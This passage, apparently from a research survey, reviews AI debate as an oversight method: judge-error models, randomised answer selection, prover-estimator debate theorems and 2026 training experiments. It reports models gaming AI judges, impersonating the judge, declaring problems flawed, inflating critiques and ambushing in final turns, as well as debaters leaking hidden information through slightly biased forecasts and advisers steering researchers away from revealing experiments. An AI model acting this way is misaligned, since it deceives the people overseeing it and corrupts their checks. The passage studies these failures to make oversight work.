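Three of the sketch's four authors later raised a similar problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued that AI research agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if none of them meant to. Training pushes the agents' mistakes towards the kinds that reviewers miss, and agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. In the post version, Bowkis and colleagues wrote that debate may not work for such research because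 it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that aren't independent. This doubt applies to the earlier safety case, which was also about AI research.

The original sketch had already concluded that its argument was "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique from safety engineering, argues that alignment safety cases take their name from an established practice but neglect much of the work it involves, which is identifying and reducing hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch covers the model's use as well as its training, but it starts from a training method and sets out what would make that method sufficient. It examines only one of its three threats in detail.

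### When judges make the same mistake

A week after the agenda appeared, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposed a way to deal with consistent mistakes by human judges. Irving assumed that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true. Her opponent, Bob, may replace the judges' answers with his own on any set of questions making up at most ε of the total.

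Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. Alice claims that an experiment's result is genuine. If her case depends on a single human judgement, Bob overrules it and wins. If it consists of 25 separate comparisons and needs only a majority of them, Bob can overrule ten, but the other 15 still support her. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with arguments that hold up wherever the judges' mistakes are.

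It is hard to decide which questions to count. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange ones where people do much worse. The rule also requires Bob to commit in advance to which answers he will reject, on far more questions than he could list. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up, as in cross-examination, but this copy might have to work out a great deal beforehand.

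A reader, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could choose ε when many questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". The method would base the safety margin on how much caution still lets the system make progress, instead of on how often people are wrong.

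### Too many correct answers

Even with a perfect judge, a model has some freedom in how it answers, because many tasks have more than one good answer. Pfau and Irving addressed this in *Unexploitable search* (2025). They gave the example of an AI adviser whose suggestions for experiments are all sound but never touch on something the researchers have overlooked. Debating any one of those suggestions would give no reason to penalise the model.

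Suppose ten experiments are equally good, and one of them would reveal that the adviser is untrustworthy. A dishonest adviser always recommends one of the other nine. If it had to choose at random each time, it would have about an 88% chance of recommending the revealing experiment at least once in 20 requests.

Pfau and Irving proposed a game to force this randomness without anyone having to know what Alice is trying to hide. Before Alice answers, Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil". If Alice's answer breaks the rule, Bob wins, provided he can produce an equally good answer that doesn't. In the example, Bob's best rule allows only one of the ten experiments. If Alice never recommends the revealing one, Bob picks it every time and always wins. Her best strategy is to choose each experiment with equal probability, so that Bob can't exploit a pattern.

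Choosing at random among good-looking answers is safe only if enough of them are harmless. Pfau and Irving assumed that every bad answer has a good one close to it, which guarantees only that half of Alice's answers are good. A critic in the comments saw no way to raise that share from half to nearly all, and preferred training models to stay close to what a careful person would do. The reply was that randomness could still stop a model from pursuing the same hidden goal across many tasks, and that the critic's method would need a lot of work from people at least as capable as the model. Neither side had tested its proposal against the other's on this problem.

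### Honest debaters with a hidden aim

Debaters have the same freedom in choosing their evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can choose evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the correct verdict, but also receives information about the cause of the damage, which was not the question under debate.

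Holland and colleagues showed this mathematically for doubly-efficient debate, the version in which Alice forecasts how people would answer each question and Bob can challenge a forecast. Alice raises every forecast by a tiny amount Δ if a hidden fact is true and lowers it by Δ if the fact is false. Each step then works like a toss of a very slightly biased coin. The judge learns almost nothing from one toss, but the direction of the bias becomes clear over a long enough series.

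If Δ is small enough, Bob has no grounds for a successful challenge, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. The information in the transcript grows in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the hidden fact is largely exposed. In the most stable case the theorem covers, Δ has to be below about 0.04 percentage points, so Alice would need roughly six million steps. A practical system would probably tolerate larger errors, and at one percentage point about 10,000 steps would do. (Both figures leave out a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.)

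As a partial remedy, Bob can also challenge a persistent lean over many steps. If he looks at 10,000 steps together, he can catch a lean about a sixth as large as the one the original rules tolerate. This requires more work from the judge. Holland and colleagues claimed only to limit this one strategy, not to keep hidden information out of transcripts in general.

They called their concern complementary to the debate safety case, and it doesn't refute any of the four claims, but it does show that a low error rate can't rule out every kind of misuse. Buhl and colleagues had acknowledged this limit, writing that debate might miss papers that were true but subtly misleading. The theorem also covers only what a debater could do, and nobody has shown that trained debaters do it. The extra information isn't necessarily harmful, since an engineer might be glad to learn about the maintenance. It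 becomes dangerous if a debater uses it to manipulate the judge or to pass messages to another system.

### The Alignment Project

The institute's largest contribution outside its own research was the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million that it launched in July 2025 with backing from governments, charities and companies including Amazon and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could apply for up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. For comparison, Transformer estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

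By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million and announced a second round for that summer. The project's website later said that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* mentions plans for other academic grants.

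Neither the government's announcement nor the project's main page gives the share of funding that went to debate. In its call for proposals, UK AISI explained that many of its alignment questions concerned scalable oversight and debate because its own team had worked on those topics, not because it considered them more important. The section on cognitive science drew on the problems that Irving and Askell had set out in 2019. Applicants could also propose work on anything else, so the number of questions about debate is weak evidence of how much money it received.

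OpenAI and Anthropic were now helping to fund a programme whose research questions came partly from work on debate, though neither had to use the results in training its own models.

### Adversaria and Basinland

Irving, who has since helped launch the alignment organization Resolution, gave the keynote at the Alignment Project's conference on 28 October 2025. Edmund Lau wrote most of the published version, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, from Irving's draft. It describes two worlds we might be in. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem. A capable system will find and exploit any gap between what its developers asked for and what they wanted, so safety methods have to withstand the worst case, and partial solutions are dangerous because they make people overconfident. In "Basinland", alignment is still hard, but nothing actively works against it. If developers get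 a model close enough to good behaviour, further training and help from other AI systems can correct the remaining problems, and several imperfect methods can work together.

Irving said in the talk that "we don't know" which world we are in. He thought the answer might even depend on how companies train and use their models.

The value of debate depends on the answer. In Adversaria, debate could fail without the missing exploration guarantee, because a model would have a strong reason to hold back in training. In Basinland, a company might benefit from debate even without a complete proof, if it made training rewards somewhat more accurate. Irving still wanted, as he had at OpenAI, to combine debate with ways of looking inside a model.

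By then he was presenting the Alignment Project as a set of bets across many fields, with a real chance that all of them would fail. He thought even failure could be useful, because good evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would help governments decide how much time they needed.

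## Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 answer to obfuscated arguments

Obfuscated arguments defeat recursive debate because the honest debater has to choose which subclaim to attack without knowing where the flaw is. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a game in which the honest debater never has to make that choice. Irving had left DeepMind for UK AISI more than a year earlier, but his two co-authors still worked at DeepMind.

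The main theorem of the first version contained an error. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed it. The corrected version, which appeared in July 2026, keeps the outline of the game but changes the size of the rewards and the conditions of the theorem.

### The moves and the scoring

The two players have different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and argues for her answer. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

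1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states how likely he thinks a "yes" is.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. An agreed rule determines how they settle the claim, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true".
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His estimate for one subclaim can depend on the answers to earlier ones.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
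5. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last subclaim directly.

Each time Alice says which way an estimate is wrong, she earns

stake × direction × (outcome − Bob's estimate)

The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the outcome is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Bob gave a subclaim a 70% probability, Alice said "too high" and the person finds the subclaim false, Alice earns 0.7 of the stake. Bob loses whatever Alice earns.

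In the earlier rounds, a computer settles each claim without human review. It draws an answer to each new subclaim at random, using Bob's probabilities, and applies the agreed rule. On average, the outcome equals the probability that Bob's new estimates imply for the claim. Alice therefore gains if his new estimates contradict his old one in the direction she predicted, which keeps Bob from calling a claim improbable and then accepting every reason for it.

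The stakes grow as the debate goes on. In a debate with three levels of splitting, they might be 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the three consistency checks, and 1 for the human verdict. At the start, the computer also draws "yes" or "no" from Bob's first estimate, and Alice receives a reward of 1/256 if the draw matches her answer.

### Ten subclaims and one hidden flaw

Suppose Alice claims that a computer program works. Her claim rests on ten subclaims, one for each part of the program, and it is true only if all ten parts are correct. One part contains a bug. Both players know from a test run that the program gives a wrong result, but neither can tell which part causes it. A person can check any single part.

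In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to pick one part for the person to check. He would have a one in ten chance of finding the bug, so Alice would win nine debates out of ten with a claim that both players know is false.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob says that the program has no chance of working and that each of the ten parts has a 90% chance of being correct. If he treated the parts as independent, the 90% estimates would imply a 35% chance that the whole program works (0.9 to the tenth power), and Alice could exploit the contradiction. But Bob knows that one part must be wrong, so he adjusts his estimate for each part on the assumption that the earlier ones are correct. He gives part 1 a 9 in 10 chance of being correct. If part 1 is correct, part 2 has an 8 in 9 chance, and so on down to part 9, with 1 in 2. If the first nine are correct, part 10 has no chance. Together, these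 estimates give the program no chance of working, which matches his first estimate.

Alice now picks part 7 and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the person finds the part correct and she earns 0.1. The tenth time, the part contains the bug and she loses 0.9. Her average is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" reverses the signs, so the average is still zero. Picking any other part also averages zero. Bob hasn't found the bug, but Alice can't gain from his uncertainty because she is just as uncertain.

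Alice also loses the opening payment by lying. Bob estimated a zero probability that the program works, so the computer always draws "no", which doesn't match Alice's "yes". If she had admitted the program was broken, her answer would have matched the draw.

But if Alice secretly knew that the bug was in part 7, she could pick that part, say "too high" and earn 0.9 every time. The proof therefore has to show that Bob can use whatever Alice knows.

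### What the theorem guarantees

An honest Alice with a good enough argument can always secure a small payoff. If she often answers wrongly, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average payoff below that amount. She therefore does best by answering correctly.

The proof constructs this Bob in steps. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely, which for ten subclaims means 1,024 combinations. If some test based on Alice's strategy can tell his estimates from the true answers, his estimates shift in the direction the test suggests, and the process repeats. This procedure is called online gradient descent, and a known result limits how many shifts can occur. Once no such test remains, Alice can't, on average, tell which way Bob is wrong. Similarly, if it rains on 90% of the days when a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, someone with no better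 information can't make money by betting against the forecaster.

For the exact statement, let q be the number of subclaims in each split, d the number of levels and n the length of the question in bits. The number ρ measures how stable the argument is. If Bob's estimate for every subclaim is within e of the truth, the probability he implies for the claim is within ρe of the truth. The corrected proof establishes two results:

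- Completeness: Suppose Alice has a strategy that correctly answers the question and every subclaim, and that her argument has stability ρ. If each of these conditions holds for at least a share 1 − γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them she can secure an average payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
- Soundness: For any strategy of Alice's and any η above zero, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly.

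An honest Alice must find a suitable way to split each claim and know the answers to the subclaims. Bob needs a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that can consult Alice's strategy at every step. The judge gives one verdict per debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's in terms of how it grows when q is fixed. With ten subclaims, three levels and an η of 0.001, the formula gives about 10^17 times n, leaving out an unspecified constant. Checking every claim at the bottom of the argument would take far less effort, since there are only 1,000. In deeper debates, η has to shrink along with the payoff, so Bob's effort grows roughly as ρ^(2d), while the number of bottom claims grows as q^d. The bound therefore shows a saving in effort only if ρ² is smaller than q.

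In this result, Alice gets fewer than 5% of questions wrong if both players are close enough to equilibrium and each condition for completeness fails on at most 1% of questions.

### Stable and unstable arguments

The argument about the program has a ρ of 10, because small doubts about each of the ten parts can add up to certainty that something is wrong. A dishonest Bob can use this against a correct argument. If the program works but Bob says it doesn't and gives the same estimates as before, he is only 10 percentage points off on each part.

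With three levels of splitting, Bob needs to be off by only 0.1 points on each of the 1,000 claims at the bottom. If the stakes rise fourfold at each level, Alice earns just 0.001 for exposing him at the end. Bob avoided an opening payment of about 0.004 by disputing her answer, so he gains by lying. Raising the stakes tenfold at each level would remove his advantage, but the opening payment would fall to 1/10,000. Alice would then earn no more from honesty than she does when Bob picks subclaims at random.

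An argument with a ρ of about 4 would do much better. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To make the claim look false, Bob has to lower his probabilities for the 66 studies by about 26 percentage points on average. If the argument has this form at all three levels, he must still be at least 1.7 points off on some claim at the bottom. Alice can gain 0.017 there, so Bob loses more from the lie than the 0.004 it saved him.

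Both the rule and the strength of the evidence matter. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and ρ would be 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to sensitivity analysis in scientific reviews, where researchers drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

Soundness doesn't require stability, because Bob defeats a false argument by giving probabilities that Alice can't beat, and he can do this however the subclaims combine. The argument about the broken program was unstable, yet Alice could gain no reward from it. Completeness does require stability, because otherwise Bob can spread his doubts so thinly across the subclaims that an honest Alice gains nothing by exposing them. With an unstable argument, the system may therefore miss a correct answer, but it won't reward Alice for a false one.

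Requiring stable arguments could be a serious limitation, because both players may know the right answer to a question and still have no stable argument for it. For example, a long mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

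In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post announcing the paper, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe a way to make some arguments stable. Alice gathers many independent pieces of evidence for each basic claim and takes a majority vote. But 25 studies that all rely on the same faulty data count as only one piece of evidence. The protocol doesn't check for this, so people would need another way to detect it. Missing such a dependence affects safety as well as usefulness, because a false claim could win the vote.

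### What Barnes and others made of it

Barnes, who had helped discover obfuscated arguments and by then led METR, commented on the announcement. She was "really impressed" by the technical work, but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed it was going to change.

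Jacob Pfau, of UK AISI's alignment team, asked why. He thought most people who knew about the problem should update significantly on learning that it affects only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original challenge was to tell those arguments apart from honest ones that are also long and fragile, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. The theorem supports her reading, because under it honest arguments can win only if they are stable.

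She saw two broad reasons for hope. First, the problem might rarely arise in practice, because dishonest debaters might find it hard to build obfuscated arguments for most claims, or honest ones might usually have an argument that is short and stable enough. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to detect when the debaters know enough to find a flaw quickly, as they do for the proof about the primality test but not for the factors of RSA-2048.

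Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes replied that the definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. This was true of the 2025 version, which required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. The corrected version allows errors to grow, but the reward for honesty shrinks as they grow.

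Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so few researchers had studied the problem in detail. UK AISI hoped to arrange more experiments with people and build datasets that test for it.

Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted success to mean that judges reach the correct answer "with very high reliability", rather than that debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing a small difference takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. OpenAI's 90% target had been the kind of standard she wanted. Irving said he had recently told Pfau that this standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones, and he encouraged Barnes and Pfau to discuss it.

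Pfau suggested a test of how often stable arguments exist. Debaters who can read a mathematics textbook argue, before a judge who can't, about whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The dishonest debater could present a valid proof that the book doesn't use, so checking the proofs wouldn't settle the question. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, a matter of taste similar to deciding which experiment to run next. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

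A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the two players have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is stronger than Bob or very different from him, she may have arguments he can't defend against. Irving thought Bob would also need access to Alice's thoughts or the material she was working from.

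Charlie Steiner raised the problem of consistent human bias. If people always find unpleasant claims improbable, Alice could choose subclaims that force Bob either to disagree with the judge or to contradict himself. Irving said such a bias could make the result unsafe even if people checked every branch of the argument, so faster checking wouldn't fix it. He wanted more work on protocols that might tolerate certain kinds of error. He was particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research. Many organizations planned to supervise these systems with such methods, and he thought people were too ready to believe that a new safety scheme would succeed.

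### Whether training would find the equilibrium

UK AISI's safety case depends on training to bring the debaters close to an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't show that it will. The procedure that builds Bob in the proof can't be run in practice, because every shift requires a comparison with the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training has to produce one using only the rewards from the game.

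Bob's best strategy can also change whenever Alice's does, because the theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against a well-prepared opponent. They also suggest using the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible answers as Bob's estimates.

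Another difficulty is that the reward for honesty is small. In the three-level example it is about 0.004, while a single verdict can add or subtract nearly a whole point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, or 64 in this case, compared with q^d for random checking. They add that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had succeeded. This works only if Bob has learned to play well, since her payoff would also rise if he were a poor estimator.

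In the first reported test with trained language models, the players settled into degenerate strategies (Guan and Hou, *When Debate Fails*, 2026).

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, October 2026) offers a theoretical improvement that replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler task. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in her answers. If this sensitivity, ρ, exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

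In the example with 99 studies, Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those answers must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a wrong one. With three levels and a ρ of 4, he exposes a false claim at least once in every 64 debates on average. Repeating the debate about 290 times would give him a 99% chance of exposing it, while the full argument has 970,299 claims at its lowest level.

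Bob's strategy works against any Alice because he doesn't have to know which subclaims are false or how she will play. An honest Alice with a stable argument also wins whatever Bob does. Li and colleagues argue that training finds these dominant strategies much more easily than Stackelberg equilibria. Their guarantee also holds for every individual question, while the earlier one holds only on average. They didn't test either point by training models. A lying Alice may still win 63 debates out of 64, so she would have to learn from rare losses in training.

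The new protocol doesn't extend debate to unstable arguments. Li and colleagues also prove that if players can learn about human judgement only by asking what people would say, any protocol that reliably handles unstable arguments needs at least about ρ^d such queries. This count includes Bob's predictions of people's answers. To use fewer, a protocol would have to draw on other information, such as how people reach their judgements.

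### How much a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras and three others published in February 2026, reaches a much more favourable figure by assuming stronger debaters. It defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate combined, to always reach the right verdict.

Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of logic gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate must have the wrong output for its inputs, and Bob gives the number of such a gate. The judge reads that number, the gate's two inputs and Alice's output for it. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits. A circuit with a million gates requires about 23 bits, 20 of which identify the gate.

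When the judge's own calculation is long, Alice and Bob can apply the same method to it. Reading a number of bits proportional to log n is then enough for the judge to settle any problem that debate can decide.

When every bit of an n-bit question can affect the answer, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a question of a million bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* says about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is, but that figure is closer to a minimum. If the judge's calculation needed a circuit of n² gates, debate would take about 43 queries. Letting the judge choose bits at random would lower the minimum by at most about three.

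These numbers are in bits and don't measure how long a person needs to understand a disputed claim. They also depend on the debaters having unlimited computing power, which means Bob always finds the faulty gate and obfuscated arguments can't arise. The paper lists, as one of its open problems, whether debaters with limited computing power could keep the judge's reading this short.

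## Training language models by debate

Five studies from 2026 are relevant to whether training can produce debaters who play as well as the theorems assume. Three trained language models in a debate game. The other two, which trained no models, examined how a critic changes a judge's verdicts.

In most of them, a model writes its own answer, so researchers can measure whether its answers improve. Arnesen and colleagues had instead told each debater which answer to defend.

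### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the human raters used in RLHF. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) added an opponent to this process. All eleven authors did the work at Google DeepMind. Four of them had run the company's 2024 tests of debate, and another, Harri Edwards, had worked on OpenAI's prover-verifier games.

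In their game, Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob writes a critique of her solution. Each reasons first, and nobody else sees that reasoning. The judge then reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, r, and Bob's is 1 − r, so if six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

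A single score is a poor measure of how well Alice writes, because her solutions to an easy problem will score high regardless. A common remedy is to compare several attempts at the same problem. If four solutions score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is 0.5. Training makes the 0.75 solution more likely and the 0.25 solution less likely, and does not adjust the two that match the average.

To train both players, Kenton and colleagues pick one turn of the debate at random. The model plays the earlier turns once, writes several versions of the chosen turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. Training updates the model only on the chosen turn, so about half of the data trains Alice and half trains Bob. One network plays both roles with different instructions, as in the 2018 proposal. The judge stays fixed, whereas in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* it was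 trained alongside the debaters.

After training, the developer keeps Alice's first answer and discards Bob. In a shorter post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues his case whether or not his client is guilty. They accept that Bob may lie, because they care only about his effect on Alice. In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would end up telling the truth.

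The game is also much simpler than the one in the theory. Bob never offers an answer of his own, and the players don't narrow their dispute to one small claim over many rounds.

### Training against a fixed judge

The debaters were copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them itself. The debater started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

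Every problem had a known answer, but the researchers used these answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one version without Bob and another rewarded by a program that checked the final answer.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

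Suppose Alice gets 70 problems right and 30 wrong. A judge who accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.69. Alice then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones. Her reward, the share of her answers that the judge accepts, has risen from 0.69 to 0.96 though her mathematics has not improved, and the judge's MCC has fallen to 0.20.

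Similarly, when Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's MCC took much longer to decline. Training with the answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with the checker.

Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points. On a task without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there.

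Without Bob, Alice also began to insert comments in which she pretended to be the judge or an opponent. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

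Alice also trained more slowly in debate, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the training stable and only half of the data trained her solutions. Slower training would delay hacking in a single-player run too, so this may explain part of debate's advantage at any given point. It doesn't explain the difference in what Alice wrote late in training as easily. The results come from three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the answer checker. The paper puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

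Two other remedies did worse than training Alice without an opponent. She learned to hack the judge faster when it chose between two of her solutions, and her accuracy peaked lower and fell faster when she had to write in short numbered steps.

Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying during training. To check for this, the DeepMind researchers matched Alice against earlier and later versions of Bob, and Bob against earlier and later versions of Alice. Both stopped clearly improving by about 40% of the way through training, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

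### How critics hack the judge

Bob also learned to hack the judge. In early runs his critiques kept growing longer because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Soon he won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

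The word limit prevented the collapse but didn't make Bob honest. His default instructions called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because his reward came only from rejections. He sometimes pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and at other times complained that the problem didn't say whether a number had to be real. When allowed 150 words, he used bold text and emphatic language. A word limit may also stop Bob from fully explaining a subtle error.

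Lennie Wells, Joan Velja, Shi Feng and Jacob Pfau ran into the same problem in a training experiment reported in July 2026. Wells and Velja did the work in MATS, a research training programme, where Feng and Pfau mentored them. Pfau had earlier worked on debate at UK AISI. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from MATH, an easier set of competition problems.

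The MATS team tested a game with one critique and a longer one with a critique, a rebuttal and a final statement by the critic. Both produced more accurate proposals than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. After about 50 training steps on the longer game, the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. Sometimes it agreed that a proposal looked right, then attacked it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

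Proposals could keep improving while the judge got worse, because training depends on differences between scores. Even a judge that is far too harsh can reward correct proposals more than wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones, a correct proposal earns six times as much on average. A proposer who fools the judge does more damage, because wrong answers then earn high rewards. Hacking by Alice therefore lowered accuracy in DeepMind's experiment, while moderate hacking by the critic did not lower it in either experiment. The training signal disappears only when the critic wins nearly every time, as Bob did before the word limit.

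Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model had almost mastered the MATS team's problems before training began. They think the team had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or under 600 words, to leave room for improvement. The team also ran each version only once and put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison.

The team suggested penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time, as in OpenAI's 2020 rules.

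### Whether the critic has to learn

In a zero-sum game, a stronger critic should force the proposer to improve. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one, and conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in a study that Pfau also co-wrote.

Like Khan and colleagues, its researchers kept the highest-scoring of many samples, a method called best-of-N selection, instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A smaller Qwen model then estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

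If the procedure draws n of N solutions at random, with repeats allowed, it picks the one ranked k from the bottom with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1 and about an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers can apply the same selection to the critic, keeping the critique that lowers the judge's score most. This lets them strengthen either player separately without any training.

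On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. As a control, giving the model more tokens to think with instead of a critic did not work as well. Additional turns also helped on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual grid puzzles. On formal proofs in Lean, a critique helped but a rebuttal hurt, and extra thinking worked better than debate.

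Strengthening the critic or the rebuttal made no measurable difference on average. An ordinary critique from a model told to attack the solution was enough. This is only weak evidence that critic training is useless, because the main tests used just 28 questions and the method can't detect small effects. A follow-up comment on the study found that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique added little in most settings.

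One example shows how hard it can be to tell a good critique from a bad one. A proposed program calculated how many random moves, on average, it takes to visit every point of a type of network. The weaker critique worked through a centre with two branches, accepted the program's answer of 6 and gave no counterexample. The stronger one gave the correct answer as 4, and the judge's confidence in the program fell from 59% to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The judge was right that the program was wrong, but relied on a wrong calculation. The correct answer is 5, because the first move reaches one branch and reaching the other takes four more on average.

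Best-of-N treats each question separately, so it can't teach a proposer a trick that works on every question. Training can teach such a trick, and in DeepMind's baseline this happened quickly. In a side experiment with a fifth of the data, Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. A frozen critic may therefore be good enough for one round of selection but fail after many training steps, once the proposer has learned what the critic misses. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. DeepMind's runs with frozen critics were preliminary, and Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training.

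### When a weak judge benefits

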